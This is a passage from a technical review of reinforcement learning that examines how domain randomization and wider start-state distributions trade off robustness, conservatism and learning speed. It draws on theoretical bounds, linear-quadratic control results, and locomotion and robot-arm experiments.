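| Trained in both, no memory | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Trained in both, with memory | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Sees which environment it is in | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The policy trained only in A plays $a$ throughout, because nothing in its training ever punished that choice.

### Conservatism, identification and learning time

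*Conservatism* is the loss from choosing actions that are acceptable under all conditions instead of actions that are excellent under the actual ones. The memoryless policy loses 30 points this way in either environment. More training can't recover those points, because always playing $c$ is the best a memoryless policy can do. The loss grows by 3 points with each additional step in the episode.

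The policy with memory loses 5 points on average identifying the environment, since its trial of $a$ fails half the time. This loss doesn't grow with the length of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, the memoryless policy would lose 3,000 points out of 10,000, and the policy with memory would still lose 5. In an episode of one step, memory would be useless, because the episode would end before the policy could use what it had learned.

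If A is the nominal task, the table's policy with memory loses nothing on it. But a policy that tries $b$ first also averages 95, and loses 10 points in A. Training for the average favors neither policy, so the measured loss on the nominal task could be 0 or 10.

The table describes finished policies, so it doesn't show the extra learning time. An agent trained in both environments spends only half its episodes in each. It also has more to learn. A memoryless agent that repeats one action has three policies to choose from, while an agent that picks an opening action, looks at the reward, and then sticks to one action for the other nine steps has 21: nine that open with $a$, nine that open with $b$ and three that open with $c$.

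The safe action can also delay the discovery of the better plan. Suppose the agent has settled on $c$. If it opens with $a$ and then returns to $c$ whatever happens, it earns 68 on average, 2 less than before. Opening with $a$ improves on $c$ only once the agent has also learned to react to the result, which it gets little practice at while it rarely opens with $a$. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, the agent similarly stopped visiting the state it still had something to learn about. Continued exploration can overcome this delay, but it can't remove the conservatism of a memoryless policy.

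### How much a policy with memory can still lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, extend this reasoning to tasks with many states. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ environments that share their states and actions but differ in how actions change the state. Each training episode takes place in one of them, drawn with equal probability. They assume the real world is one of the $M$ environments, but nobody knows which.

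Their theorems assume that training has already found the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the whole history of an episode. The *sim-to-real gap* is the return of the real world's specialist minus the return of this policy, both in the real world.

The theorems also assume that, in every environment, some policy can take the agent from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Without this assumption, a single wrong guess could be irreversible, and Chen and colleagues give a case in which the gap grows in proportion to the episode length $H$.

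The bound depends on how easily the agent can tell the environments apart. Suppose that for every pair of environments there is some state and action after which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. With $S$ states, the gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

This barely grows with the length of the episode, much like the fixed price of identification in the ten-step example. If some environments are too similar to tell apart quickly, the bound becomes

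$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

Making an episode four times as long then roughly doubles the bound on the total loss, so the bound on the loss per step halves. Chen and colleagues also proved that growth with $\sqrt H$ is unavoidable in general. For any policy with memory, some set of $M$ environments leads to a gap of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ or more.

The proof starts with an argument about averages. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ to the specialist in each of the $M$ environments. Its losses then sum to at most $MC$, and so do those of the policy with the best average. None of those losses can be negative, so the policy with the best average loses at most $MC$ in any single environment, including the real one. In the ten-step example, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to open with $a$ or $b$ loses 5 on average in each environment. Any policy with the best average therefore loses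 at most 10 in any one environment, and the policy that always opens with $a$ loses exactly 10 in B.

The worst-case loss of a policy without memory, however, grows in proportion to $H$, as the loss of 3 points per step did. Chen and colleagues point out that practitioners often train recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next and can adapt to the environment during an episode.

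Friction and mass vary continuously, so the number of possible environments is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the trained policy's return changes smoothly as conditions move slightly away from the real ones. Part of their bound is divided by the probability that training draws conditions close to the real ones. Doubling the range of one uniformly drawn parameter halves that probability, so doubling the ranges of five independent parameters makes that part of the bound 32 times larger. This is a reason not to randomize more widely than the uncertainty about the real robot requires.

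Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that narrows the training range by choosing the distribution of simulator parameters under which recorded movements of the real system are most likely. They prove that this distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and no other distribution would fit the data equally well. With enough data, the policy specializes in the recorded system and gives up little performance on it. If the floor later changes, however, the policy will have had little practice on the new one.

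None of these gap bounds measures training time. Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the best policy, so their results cover conservatism and identification but not the training needed to find that policy.

### Average return and worst-case return

Domain randomization normally maximizes the average over conditions. A designer who fears rare failures may instead want the policy whose return under the worst conditions in a set $\mathcal C$ is highest:

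$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{c\in\mathcal C}V^{\pi}_{c}$$

When A and B are equally likely, action $c$ is the best choice for a memoryless agent under both the average and the worst-case objective. But if A makes up 80% of the episodes, always playing $a$ averages 80, which beats $c$ on the average objective even though $a$ earns nothing in B. Action $c$ is still best under the worst-case objective, which doesn't depend on how likely each environment is. A policy trained on the average can thus fail completely under conditions that were included in training but rare.

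A memoryless policy can compromise between these two by playing $a$ with probability $q$ and $c$ otherwise, which earns $70+30q$ in A and $70-70q$ in B. Each 3 points gained in A lowers earnings in B by 7. Memory removes most of this conflict, because the agent that tosses a coin for its opening action averages 95 in both environments. No policy can guarantee more.

A *robust Markov decision process* is the standard model for the worst-case objective. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The robust version replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible ones, called the *uncertainty set*, and measures a policy by its return under the worst choice from that set.

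Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether meeting this extra demand requires more samples. For each state and action separately, their uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution within a distance $\sigma$ of the nominal one. The worst case may therefore combine a slippery floor in one posture with a sticky floor in the next, which no single friction coefficient would produce. This can make the robust policy more cautious than one optimized for the worst single floor.

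The learner uses samples only from the nominal simulator to estimate the nominal transition probabilities, then computes the policy with the best worst-case return over an uncertainty set around that estimate. The table gives the number of samples needed to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return, leaving out constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs. The standard problem has no uncertainty set, and the last column compares the formulas at $\gamma=0.99$.

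| Problem | Samples needed | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $n/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Robust, total variation distance, $\sigma=0.1$ | $n/((1-\gamma)^2\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ | 1/10 |
| Robust, chi-squared divergence, $\sigma=1$ | $n/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

Robustness reduces the number of samples needed tenfold when total variation is the measure of distance, and raises it a hundredfold with the other measure. Shi and colleagues proved that under total variation the robust problem never needs more samples than the standard one, up to logarithmic factors. Both problems need the same number when $\sigma$ is below about $1-\gamma$.

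An example suggests why the measure matters so much. Suppose an action leads to a fall once in 10,000 tries. With a total variation distance of 0.1, the worst case can shift 10% of the probability to the fall, whether its nominal probability was 1 in 10,000 or zero, so the learner doesn't need to know the nominal probability precisely. Because the worst case can occur at every step, rewards in the distant future also count for little, which leaves less to estimate.

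The chi-squared divergence measures changes relative to the nominal probability. At $\sigma=1$, the fall's probability can rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100 in the worst case, but a fall that was impossible stays impossible. The difference between rare and impossible therefore matters a great deal, and the learner needs about 10,000 samples to see one fall.

These results don't directly measure how much domain randomization slows learning, since it collects samples under varied conditions and usually maximizes average performance across them. They do show that learning a more robust policy doesn't always take more samples.

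### Linear-quadratic control

Control theory offers a simpler setting in which researchers can calculate many of these effects. In *linear-quadratic control*, the next state depends linearly on the current state $x_t$ and the action $u_t$, plus random noise $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The controller has to minimize a quadratic cost that penalizes both the state's distance from zero and the control effort. If the designer knows $A$ and $B$, a standard formula gives the best controller, which multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix. Drawing $A$ and $B$ at random and minimizing the average cost turns this into a small model of domain randomization.

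Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, show how much memory can matter with the example $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the state grows in magnitude by 10% per step in both systems. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t=kx_t$, and the state shrinks only if $|a+k|<1$. So $k$ must be between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second. No value of $k$ works for both, so every such controller lets the state grow without limit in at least one system.

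The controller $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses one step of memory, stabilizes both systems. Without control, the state keeps its sign when $a=1.1$ and changes sign at every step when $a=-1.1$, so in both systems $x_{t+1}$ would have the same sign as $x_{t-1}$. Subtracting a fraction of $x_{t-1}$ therefore brings the next state closer to zero, and disturbances eventually shrink by about 15% per step.

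Memory isn't always enough if the controller must be linear. Fujinami and colleagues give a second example, $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t$ with $b$ either 1.1 or −1.1, so the same push moves the state in opposite directions in the two systems. No linear controller stabilizes both, with or without memory. A nonlinear controller could push once, observe which way the state moved and act accordingly, as the agent did when it tried action $a$.

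A longer memory also makes the controller harder to train. Fujinami and colleagues randomized the mass and length of a simulated pendulum between 0.5 and 5.0 and gave the controller more and more past states. The cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the latest five. In a test with $a=\pm2$, a controller using the latest five states lowered the cost to 5.1, while a more flexible controller with internal memory lowered it only to 21.8 and took more updates. The flexible controller had a smaller memory, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

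### Real experiments and simulated steps

Randomization can also reduce the number of experiments needed on the real system. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared three ways to design a controller after $N$ such experiments. *Certainty equivalence* fits one model to the data and treats it as exact, like narrow training in a single simulator. Robust control minimizes the cost under the worst model consistent with the data. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over models sampled around the fitted one.

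Relying on one estimated model can leave the true system unstable. Suppose the system is $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$, where the true $a$ is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. With a heavy penalty on effort, certainty equivalence gives $k=-0.0424$, which would stabilize the estimated system. But in the true system $a+k$ is about 1.008, so the state slowly grows without limit. A robust controller designed for a range of $a$ that includes 1.05 prevents this growth.

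For domain randomization, Fujinami and colleagues proved an upper bound on the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the true system. Its main terms are

$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H)$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model, $F$ measures how much information one experiment gives about the model, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the randomization. Doubling the width of every range quadruples the term with $\Sigma$. If the designer never narrows the ranges, that term stays the same no matter how many experiments follow.

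If the ranges shrink as the estimate improves, both terms fall in proportion to $1/N$. Domain randomization then improves at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, as certainty equivalence does. The bound for robust control can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap is real and comes from preparing for the worst case, but they haven't proved it.

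Their simulations of a system with three state variables support this ranking over 500 random seeds. With little data, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization overtook robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. Only the simulations show domain randomization's advantage over certainty equivalence with little data. The theorem's guarantee for domain randomization even requires more experiments than its guarantee for certainty equivalence.

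$N$ does not include the simulated steps used in training, which are what matter for a robot trained entirely in simulation. An update that averages gradients over ten sampled systems takes about ten times as much simulation as one that uses a single system. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, found that, for the same amount of computation, drawing new systems for every update gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set.

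Researchers have also proved that such training reaches the best controller, but only under restrictive conditions. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a method that lowers the average cost at every step and keeps all the sampled systems stable. It converges quickly to the best controller if the cost has no flat regions away from the optimum. Nguyen-Le and Matni derive a similar property by assuming that the systems are nearly identical, and they also need an initial controller that already stabilizes all of them. If the best achievable cost is 2, the entries of $A$ and $B$ can differ by at most about $3\times10^{-7}$ under their condition. By comparison, body mass alone varied by a factor of more than three in Hamed and colleagues' widest setting for simulated robots.

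## Locomotion experiments that widen the start states

Reda and colleagues measured most directly how wide start states affect walking robots. Returns fell much more for the two robots that topple easily than for the two that don't.

### Four robots from narrow to broad starts

The robots are Ant, which has four legs; HalfCheetah and Walker2D, which have two; and Hopper, which has one. Reda and colleagues trained them with TD3 and averaged each result over ten random seeds. The table lists the results by $\kappa$, the fraction of each joint's range that the starting angles can cover. They don't make clear whether $\kappa=0$ means one fixed pose or the simulator's default starts, but the starts hardly vary in either case.

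| Robot | κ | Trained and tested at this κ | Trained at κ = 0, tested at this κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | 3,422 | same policy |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,808 | same policy |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300 | same policy |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 529 | 326 |
| Hopper | 1 | 529 | 326 |
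| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459 | same policy |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |

When the training and test start states match, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 lowers the return by 8% for Ant, 29% for HalfCheetah, 77% for Hopper and 76% for Walker2D.

Each row with $\kappa$ above zero compares two policies on the same test, and the broadly trained policy usually earns the higher return. Its advantage is clearest in Walker2D at $\kappa=0.3$, where the broad policy earns 2,359 and the narrow policy earns 644. The broad policy's return is only 4% below what the narrow policy earns from its own starts. Hopper has no range of $\kappa$ where widening the starts loses so little return. At $\kappa=0.2$ its matched return is already down 29%, and the broad policy leads the narrow one by only 336 points.

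HalfCheetah is the exception, because the policy trained on narrow starts does slightly better, by 116 points, even on broad starts. Reda and colleagues report only averages, without the spread between seeds, so this lead may be noise. Even so, the result doesn't support their general conclusion that broader starts make a policy more robust.

The Hopper rows for $\kappa=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$ are identical to two decimal places in both columns. Averages over ten seeds would hardly ever agree that closely, so one row is probably a copying error, and the 77% drop may belong to $\kappa=0.5$.

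Reda and colleagues' evidence for slower learning is a set of learning curves. They don't report how many steps each run took to reach any common performance threshold. They also appear to score each run on its own range of starts. If so, part of the gap between the curves comes from testing the runs with wider ranges on harder starts.

### Harder starts or worse learning

The table does not include the broad policy's return on narrow starts, but we can bound how much nominal return broad training lost if we assume that a broadly trained robot does at least as well from a normal pose as from a random one. Its nominal return is then at least as high as its return on the broad test, so Ant can have lost at most 8% of its nominal return, and Walker2D at $\kappa=0.3$ at most 4%. For Walker2D at $\kappa=1$ the bound is 76%, which is too loose to tell us much.

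The three reported cells also allow a different split of the fall in matched return. In the notation of the four-cell comparison,

$$J_N(\pi_N)-J_B(\pi_B)=\big[J_N(\pi_N)-J_B(\pi_N)\big]+\big[J_B(\pi_N)-J_B(\pi_B)\big]$$

The left bracket is what the narrow policy loses when only the starts change. The right bracket compares the two policies on broad starts. For HalfCheetah the split is 807 = 690 + 116, after rounding, so most of the fall would appear even if training had not changed. The remaining 116 points, if they are real, mean that broad training did worse than it could have on broad starts, where the narrow policy scored 2,118. A single policy can be best from every start, so this shortfall would be a failure of training.

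For Walker2D at $\kappa=0.3$, the narrow policy lost 1,815 when the start states changed, and broad training recovered 1,715 of that, leaving a net loss of 100.

At $\kappa=1$, the robot may be unable to recover from some starts. Hopper and Walker2D episodes end when the robot falls, so a robot that begins badly off balance earns almost no reward. Nobody has measured the share of such starts, but if it were 76% for Walker2D and the broad policy kept its full skill from the rest, the policy's average would be close to the observed 585.

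In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) used PPO to teach a walking exoskeleton to keep its balance when pushed. They write that the start states would ideally cover every state from which the robot can recover, but that nobody knows this set before training because it depends on the best policy. They expected random poses to include many unrecoverable ones and to make learning unstable, so they started episodes from points along planned standing, walking and turning movements, with random noise added. They didn't test this expectation by training a version with fully random poses.

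Hopeless starts need not slow learning much if their episodes end quickly. Suppose three episodes in four end in a fall after 20 steps, and the fourth lasts 1,000 steps. The falls make up 75% of the episodes but under 6% of the steps. In the ten-step lock, the dead states slowed learning because failed episodes lasted longer there than in the lock itself. If episodes end at a fall, hopeless starts could severely lower the average test return and still waste little experience.

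Reda and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the variety of the agent's experience. An agent that starts each episode in a very different pose collects data from separate regions of the state space, and early in training it struggles to learn how to act in any of them. This fits the steady decline for Hopper and Walker2D as $\kappa$ rises, although a test that became steadily harder would produce the same decline.

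They explain the milder effect on Ant and HalfCheetah by static stability. These robots come to rest safely after falling, so episodes that begin in different poses soon reach similar states. If this fully explained the effect, the narrow policies should also cope with broad starts, because they would soon return to familiar states. HalfCheetah's narrow policy keeps 75% of its return, as predicted. Ant's keeps only 48%, although broad training brings the return back to within 8% of the original. Ant's broad starts therefore do lead to unfamiliar states, but ones that are easy to learn to handle. The rule for ending episodes could also explain why Ant and HalfCheetah differ from Hopper and Walker2D, because HalfCheetah episodes never end early and Ant reaches the time limit more readily than Hopper and Walker2D do. Four robots are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

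### Recovery from pushes

A push test avoids the problem of unequal starts because every policy can begin in the same state. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, ran such a test on simulated robots in MuJoCo. They used the natural policy gradient to train policies much simpler than the usual neural networks. One type was linear, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The other passed the readings through a fixed set of random sine functions before taking the weighted sum.

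Policies trained on the standard tasks walked well from a normal start but fell after small disturbances and couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then widened the range of start states. The walker began some episodes lying face down, so it had to learn both to get up and to walk in the same training run, without forgetting either. The swimmer and the ant began facing random directions and had to learn to turn.

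"Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control" compared three versions of training for the hopper and walker. The first ended an episode when the robot fell, the second removed that rule but kept narrow starts, and the third removed the rule and used diverse starts. The test was a half-second push, scored by how far the robot then travelled. The swimmer has no rule about falling, so it had only the last two versions, and its test was a turn of up to 90 degrees instead of a push. Diverse starts gave the best results even though no robot had been pushed in training, so the skill must have come from the states the robots had practised in.

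The robustness gain is more convincing than in the PyBullet table because all policies faced the same test. Comparing the two versions without the falling rule also rules out that rule as the cause. However, the redesigned tasks differed in other ways, including new reward terms for posture and heading, heavier bodies and weaker motors. Rajeswaran and colleagues also don't compare learning speed between narrow and diverse starts. They count the episodes that different kinds of policy need to reach a threshold, but only on the standard tasks.

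These experiments do show that wide starts can require a more expressive policy. On the standard walker task, the linear policy scored 5,234, close to the 5,594 of a neural network trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. With diverse starts, the linear policy still learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than those of the richer policies. A policy with 500 random sine functions did best, and a neural network came second. A very simple policy class can thus be good enough for one walking cycle but too limited for walking and getting up together, which is a mild form of the capacity condition from the theory of start states.

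### Splitting the start states among several policies

*Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* tests its method of dividing the start states into slices, usually four, on robot arms and walking robots. The method samples 10,000 starts and groups similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm. It then trains a local policy for each slice with a version of TRPO, using a penalty to keep the local policies similar to one another, including on each other's slices. Every 50 or 100 updates, it trains a central policy to imitate all the local policies, then restarts each local policy as a copy of the central one. The central policy has to handle every start without being told which slice the start belongs to.

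The baseline is ordinary TRPO trained on all the starts at once. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a block. TRPO could learn this when the block started anywhere in a square 4 cm wide, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time when the square was 30 cm wide, 56 times the area. In the Ant task, the robot has to walk to a random point on a circle. TRPO solved it with 400 million samples, and variants of the divided method needed about a tenth of that. In the stairs task, a two-legged robot climbs steps of random height and length and can sense the steps ahead.

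The table gives the average final return over five seeds for different numbers of slices.

| Training | Picking | Ant | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no slices | 0.5 | 23.7 | 564 |
| 2 slices | 14.7 | 145.2 | 1,041 |
| 4 slices | 55.3 | 146.3 | 1,138 |
| 4 slices, drawn by hand | 44.5 | 81.7 | 1,218 |
| 8 slices | 51.0 | 133.4 | 1,085 |

The paper attributes the difference to noisy gradients, but a shortage of samples per slice can't account for it. TRPO used batches as large as those of all the local policies combined, so each slice supplied roughly the same number of samples per update under both methods. The methods differed in that only TRPO combined samples from different slices in the same policy update.

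The stairs task suggests that the slices interfere with each other. TRPO learned long strides that worked well on low steps but tripped the robot on high ones, because the reward from low steps dominated the updates. With separate updates, the robot learned to stride over low steps and jump up high ones. Noise alone would not obviously favour the low steps.

The periodic merging also helped, since results were clearly worse without it on three of the five tasks, apparently because local policies got stuck in poor behavior that a restart from the central policy could break. None of these comparisons measures gradient noise directly. Rajeswaran and colleagues came closer on their walker with diverse starts by varying a setting that trades gradient noise against bias. A less noisy setting sped up early learning, but the noisiest one still reached good final performance.

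On the three arm tasks, the central policy scored almost as well as the final local policies did when the right one was chosen for each start. In picking, for example, it earned 55.3 against their 56.6. One network could therefore handle nearly everything the four local policies could, which suggests that the difficulty lay in training such a network rather than in what it could represent.

*Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that many environments have no natural division, that a poor division can hurt performance, and that local policies don't learn about the whole state space. The results with hand-drawn slices partly support these objections, since the slices lowered the Ant return from 146 to 82 but improved the result on stairs. The last objection applies less to this method, because the similarity penalty gives each local policy some data from the other slices.

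This evidence is also indirect for walking robots. The Ant and stairs tasks vary the destination or the stairs from episode to episode, but neither uses a wide range of starting poses, as the PyBullet experiments do.

### Widening late, or narrowing late

Variation may be less harmful once the agent has learned the basics. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) trained a robot hand with 24 joints to rotate a long object, using about 15 iterations of five trials each. In a simulated version of the task, adding random noise to the starting state from the first iteration "severely hindered the overall progress". When they added the noise only from the tenth iteration on, which they called delayed robustification, training succeeded and the controller became more robust.

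Kumar and colleagues tested the controllers with noise of up to 20% of the range of every state variable. The controller trained with noise kept hold of the object, while the one trained without noise dropped it in 4 of 20 trials. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the object's movements also varied visibly less under the controller trained with noise. Kumar and colleagues don't report how much early noise slowed training or whether more iterations would have overcome the slowdown.

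The learning method may cause part of the early damage, because at each iteration it fits a linear model of the hand's motion along one path from only five trials. Varied starts spread those trials over more states, and a linear model fits a wide region worse than a narrow one. After ten iterations, the controller can steer the object back towards a common path, so the trials stay closer together. A large neural network trained on millions of steps doesn't have exactly this problem, so the result is a reason to test delayed widening on walking robots but can't replace that test.

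Some later designers have widened the starts gradually. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that begins its episodes at different stages of a jump: standing, in the air, just before touchdown, or already landed near the target. At first, the standing starts are mostly deep squats, which make a jump easier to discover. As the robot's performance passes set thresholds, the standing starts expand to all reasonable standing poses. This applies delayed widening to locomotion but doesn't isolate the benefit of the delay.

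Reda and colleagues used the opposite order in another experiment in the same paper. The policy chose target joint angles, which a simple low-level controller converted into torques. The Walker2D policy easily learned to hold one standing pose forever, because the reward includes a bonus for not falling. To counter this, they trained it for 180,000 steps with broad starts at $\kappa=0.3$, and then returned to the nearly fixed default start. Broad starts presumably helped because no single set of target angles keeps the robot upright from every pose. Reda and colleagues widened the starts here to help the policy learn the *nominal* task, but they don't give a figure for the benefit.

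*Position* (2026) used the same order to train PPO in MountainCar, a small task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. For the first 2 million steps, some episodes began at random positions and speeds, and for the next 2 million, all episodes began at the default start. PPO solved the task with this schedule.

These results are compatible. Varying the start disrupted Kumar and colleagues' learner, which was already making progress from a fixed start, but it got the Walker2D agent moving after that agent had settled into standing still. Whether to widen early or late may therefore depend on whether the narrow start gives the agent a useful learning signal.

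Even a gradual schedule can fail if it uses the wrong start states. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) compares several ways to choose starts from demonstrations of a task. One schedule began near the goal and slowly spread over all the demonstrated states, while another drew uniformly from those states throughout. Both learned far more slowly than a method that chose starts by their estimated safety, and both scored much lower on the robustness tests. Neither learned a good policy within the training budget. Slower learning didn't bring more robustness here because a policy that hasn't yet learned the task has little performance to preserve.

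### Which starting poses to include

Zhang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills*, used a different algorithm, SAC, to teach a small simulated four-legged robot to stand up after a fall. They trained from six sets of starting poses and measured every learning curve on the same test poses. This makes the comparison of start distributions cleaner, because a harder test can't explain the differences between the curves.

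Zhang and colleagues' own method drops the robot in random positions and records the poses in which it comes to rest. It then estimates how long the robot needs to move from one pose to another, and groups poses that are quick to reach from a common centre. Training starts from the 43 centres. The researchers tested the final policies on 500 other resting poses. The table shows four of the six sets.

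| Starting poses in training | Training episodes | Average reward | Upright within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lying pose | 1,600 | 73.1 | 92.6% |
| Nine chosen poses | 1,600 | 73.4 | 91.6% |
| Random resting poses | 1,600 | 80.0 | 94.6% |
| 43 cluster centres | 1,200 | 81.9 | 99.4% |

With the same number of episodes, training from random poses gave a higher reward than training from a single pose. Unlike HalfCheetah in the PyBullet experiments, this robot did better on a test with varied starting poses if it had also trained on them. However, the success rates differed by only ten of the 500 test poses, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the best of three seeds for each set, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

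Training from the cluster centres worked better still and took 25% fewer episodes. The resulting policy failed from only three test poses, against 27 for the policy trained on random poses. A robot dropped at random usually lands in one of a few common poses, so random starts spend most of the training on those, while the cluster centres give it more practice with the rare ones. Preparing the centres took up to 21 hours on a desktop computer. The paper's abstract puts the number of episodes at only 60% of the baselines', but 1,200 out of 1,600 is 75%.

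The experiments on walking robots are several years old. Hamed and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 in 2026, but they varied the physics rather than the start states. Literature searches for 2025 and 2026 found no controlled study that varies the range of a walking robot's start states under different algorithms. The evidence for the large drops that Reda and colleagues measured for Hopper and Walker2D therefore comes only from TD3, and they warn that other algorithms and more realistic robots may respond differently.

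In experiments with robot arms, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as the starting states became more diverse, running PPO on more simulated robots at once made learning faster and more stable. The proposed reason is that the policy fails from many of the varied starts at first, and a small batch made up mostly of failures can erase skills it already has. A large batch is likely to also include successes from some starts. The speed-up came from adding simulated robots, so it doesn't show that diverse starts by themselves make learning faster.

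*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) comes closest to filling the missing cell in the PyBullet table. A robot arm had to insert a rod into a hole, and training episodes began with the rod held firmly, with the arm still reaching for it, or with the rod near the hole. After training on all three kinds of start, the arm succeeded in 99.5% of tests from a firm grasp, 100% from near the hole, and 96% from reaching. When training left out the reaching starts, it succeeded in 99.4% of tests from a firm grasp and 100% from near the hole, so adding them caused no visible loss on the other starts. With success rates this close to 100%, insertion could have become slower or clumsier without a visible change in the figures, which also don't show how much longer the wider training took.

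Removing either of the other two kinds of start lowered success. Without firm-grasp starts, one of the three training runs collapsed, which reduced average success to 63.8% for reaching starts and 81.3% for starts near the hole. Without the starts near the hole, all three runs failed completely.

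## Goal-reaching experiments in which wider start states speed learning up

The walking robots earned reward at every step, so a robot that started in a normal pose could learn something from every attempt. In many tasks for robot arms, reward comes only at a goal, for example when a ring reaches the bottom of a peg. An arm that always starts far from the peg may never earn a reward and so have nothing to learn from. Starting some attempts near the goal produces the first successes. Once the arm can reach the goal from those nearby states, they have a high value, and it learns to repeat actions that lead to them from further away. The value spreads backwards until it reaches the distant starts, as it did in the ten-step lock.

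Wider start states help most when the reward is hard to find. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* illustrates this in MountainCar, although it varies how often episodes restart, not where they start. Restarts brought no benefit when the agent could easily find the goal unaided, or when a penalty at every step gave it something to learn from throughout. With the penalty, very frequent restarts made performance slightly worse.

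### Growing the starts outwards from the goal

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated seven-joint arm on two goal-reaching tasks. One was to place a ring around a tight-fitting peg and slide it down. The other was to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the share of successful episodes. The test starts covered every feasible arm position that put the ring or the tip of the key within 40 cm of its target.

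The baseline was TRPO trained directly on these uniform starts. It succeeded about 10% of the time on the ring task and 2% on the key task, and only from positions very close to the goal.

Yet the uniform starts included many easy ones. In Florensa and colleagues' test sets, the ring was already on the peg in 14% of states, and the key was already in the keyhole in 22%. Having some starts near the goal was therefore not enough.

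One likely reason is that failures last longer than successes, as they did in the lock's dead states. An episode ended at the goal or after 500 steps, and TRPO updated the policy after every 50,000 steps. If 10% of episodes succeed within 50 steps and the rest time out, failures make up about 99% of the experience, and each update has only 11 successes to learn from. Florensa and colleagues noticed a related problem with a simulated point navigating a maze. The few early successes sometimes all started on one side of the goal, and TRPO then learned to move in the same direction from every position.

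The paper's own method begins with a single state in which the task is already solved. The arm makes random movements from there, and the states it passes through become the first training starts. After a few updates, the method keeps the starts from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time and makes new random movements from those. It also reuses some older starts so that the agent doesn't forget how to solve the task from them. The starts spread outwards as the agent improves. The resulting policies were tested on the same uniform starts as the baseline and reached the goal from many distant positions in both arm tasks.

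Florensa and colleagues also ran a version that grew the starts outwards but didn't select them by success rate. It still beat uniform starts, but it learned more slowly than the full method. In the maze, they were able to search the whole space for starts of the right difficulty, which improved learning further. The search took far too many samples to be practical, but the result supports the idea that the difficulty of the starts matters as well as their spread.

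The order of start states can greatly affect learning speed, as a calculation with the ten-step lock shows. An agent that starts in a random lock state needs about 68 episodes to learn the combination. Another agent could start in the last state until it has opened the lock, then in the state before that, and so on. It would have only one new action to guess at each stage, which takes two episodes on average, so it would learn all ten actions in about 20 episodes. This schedule uses one start state at a time and covers the whole lock only over the course of training.

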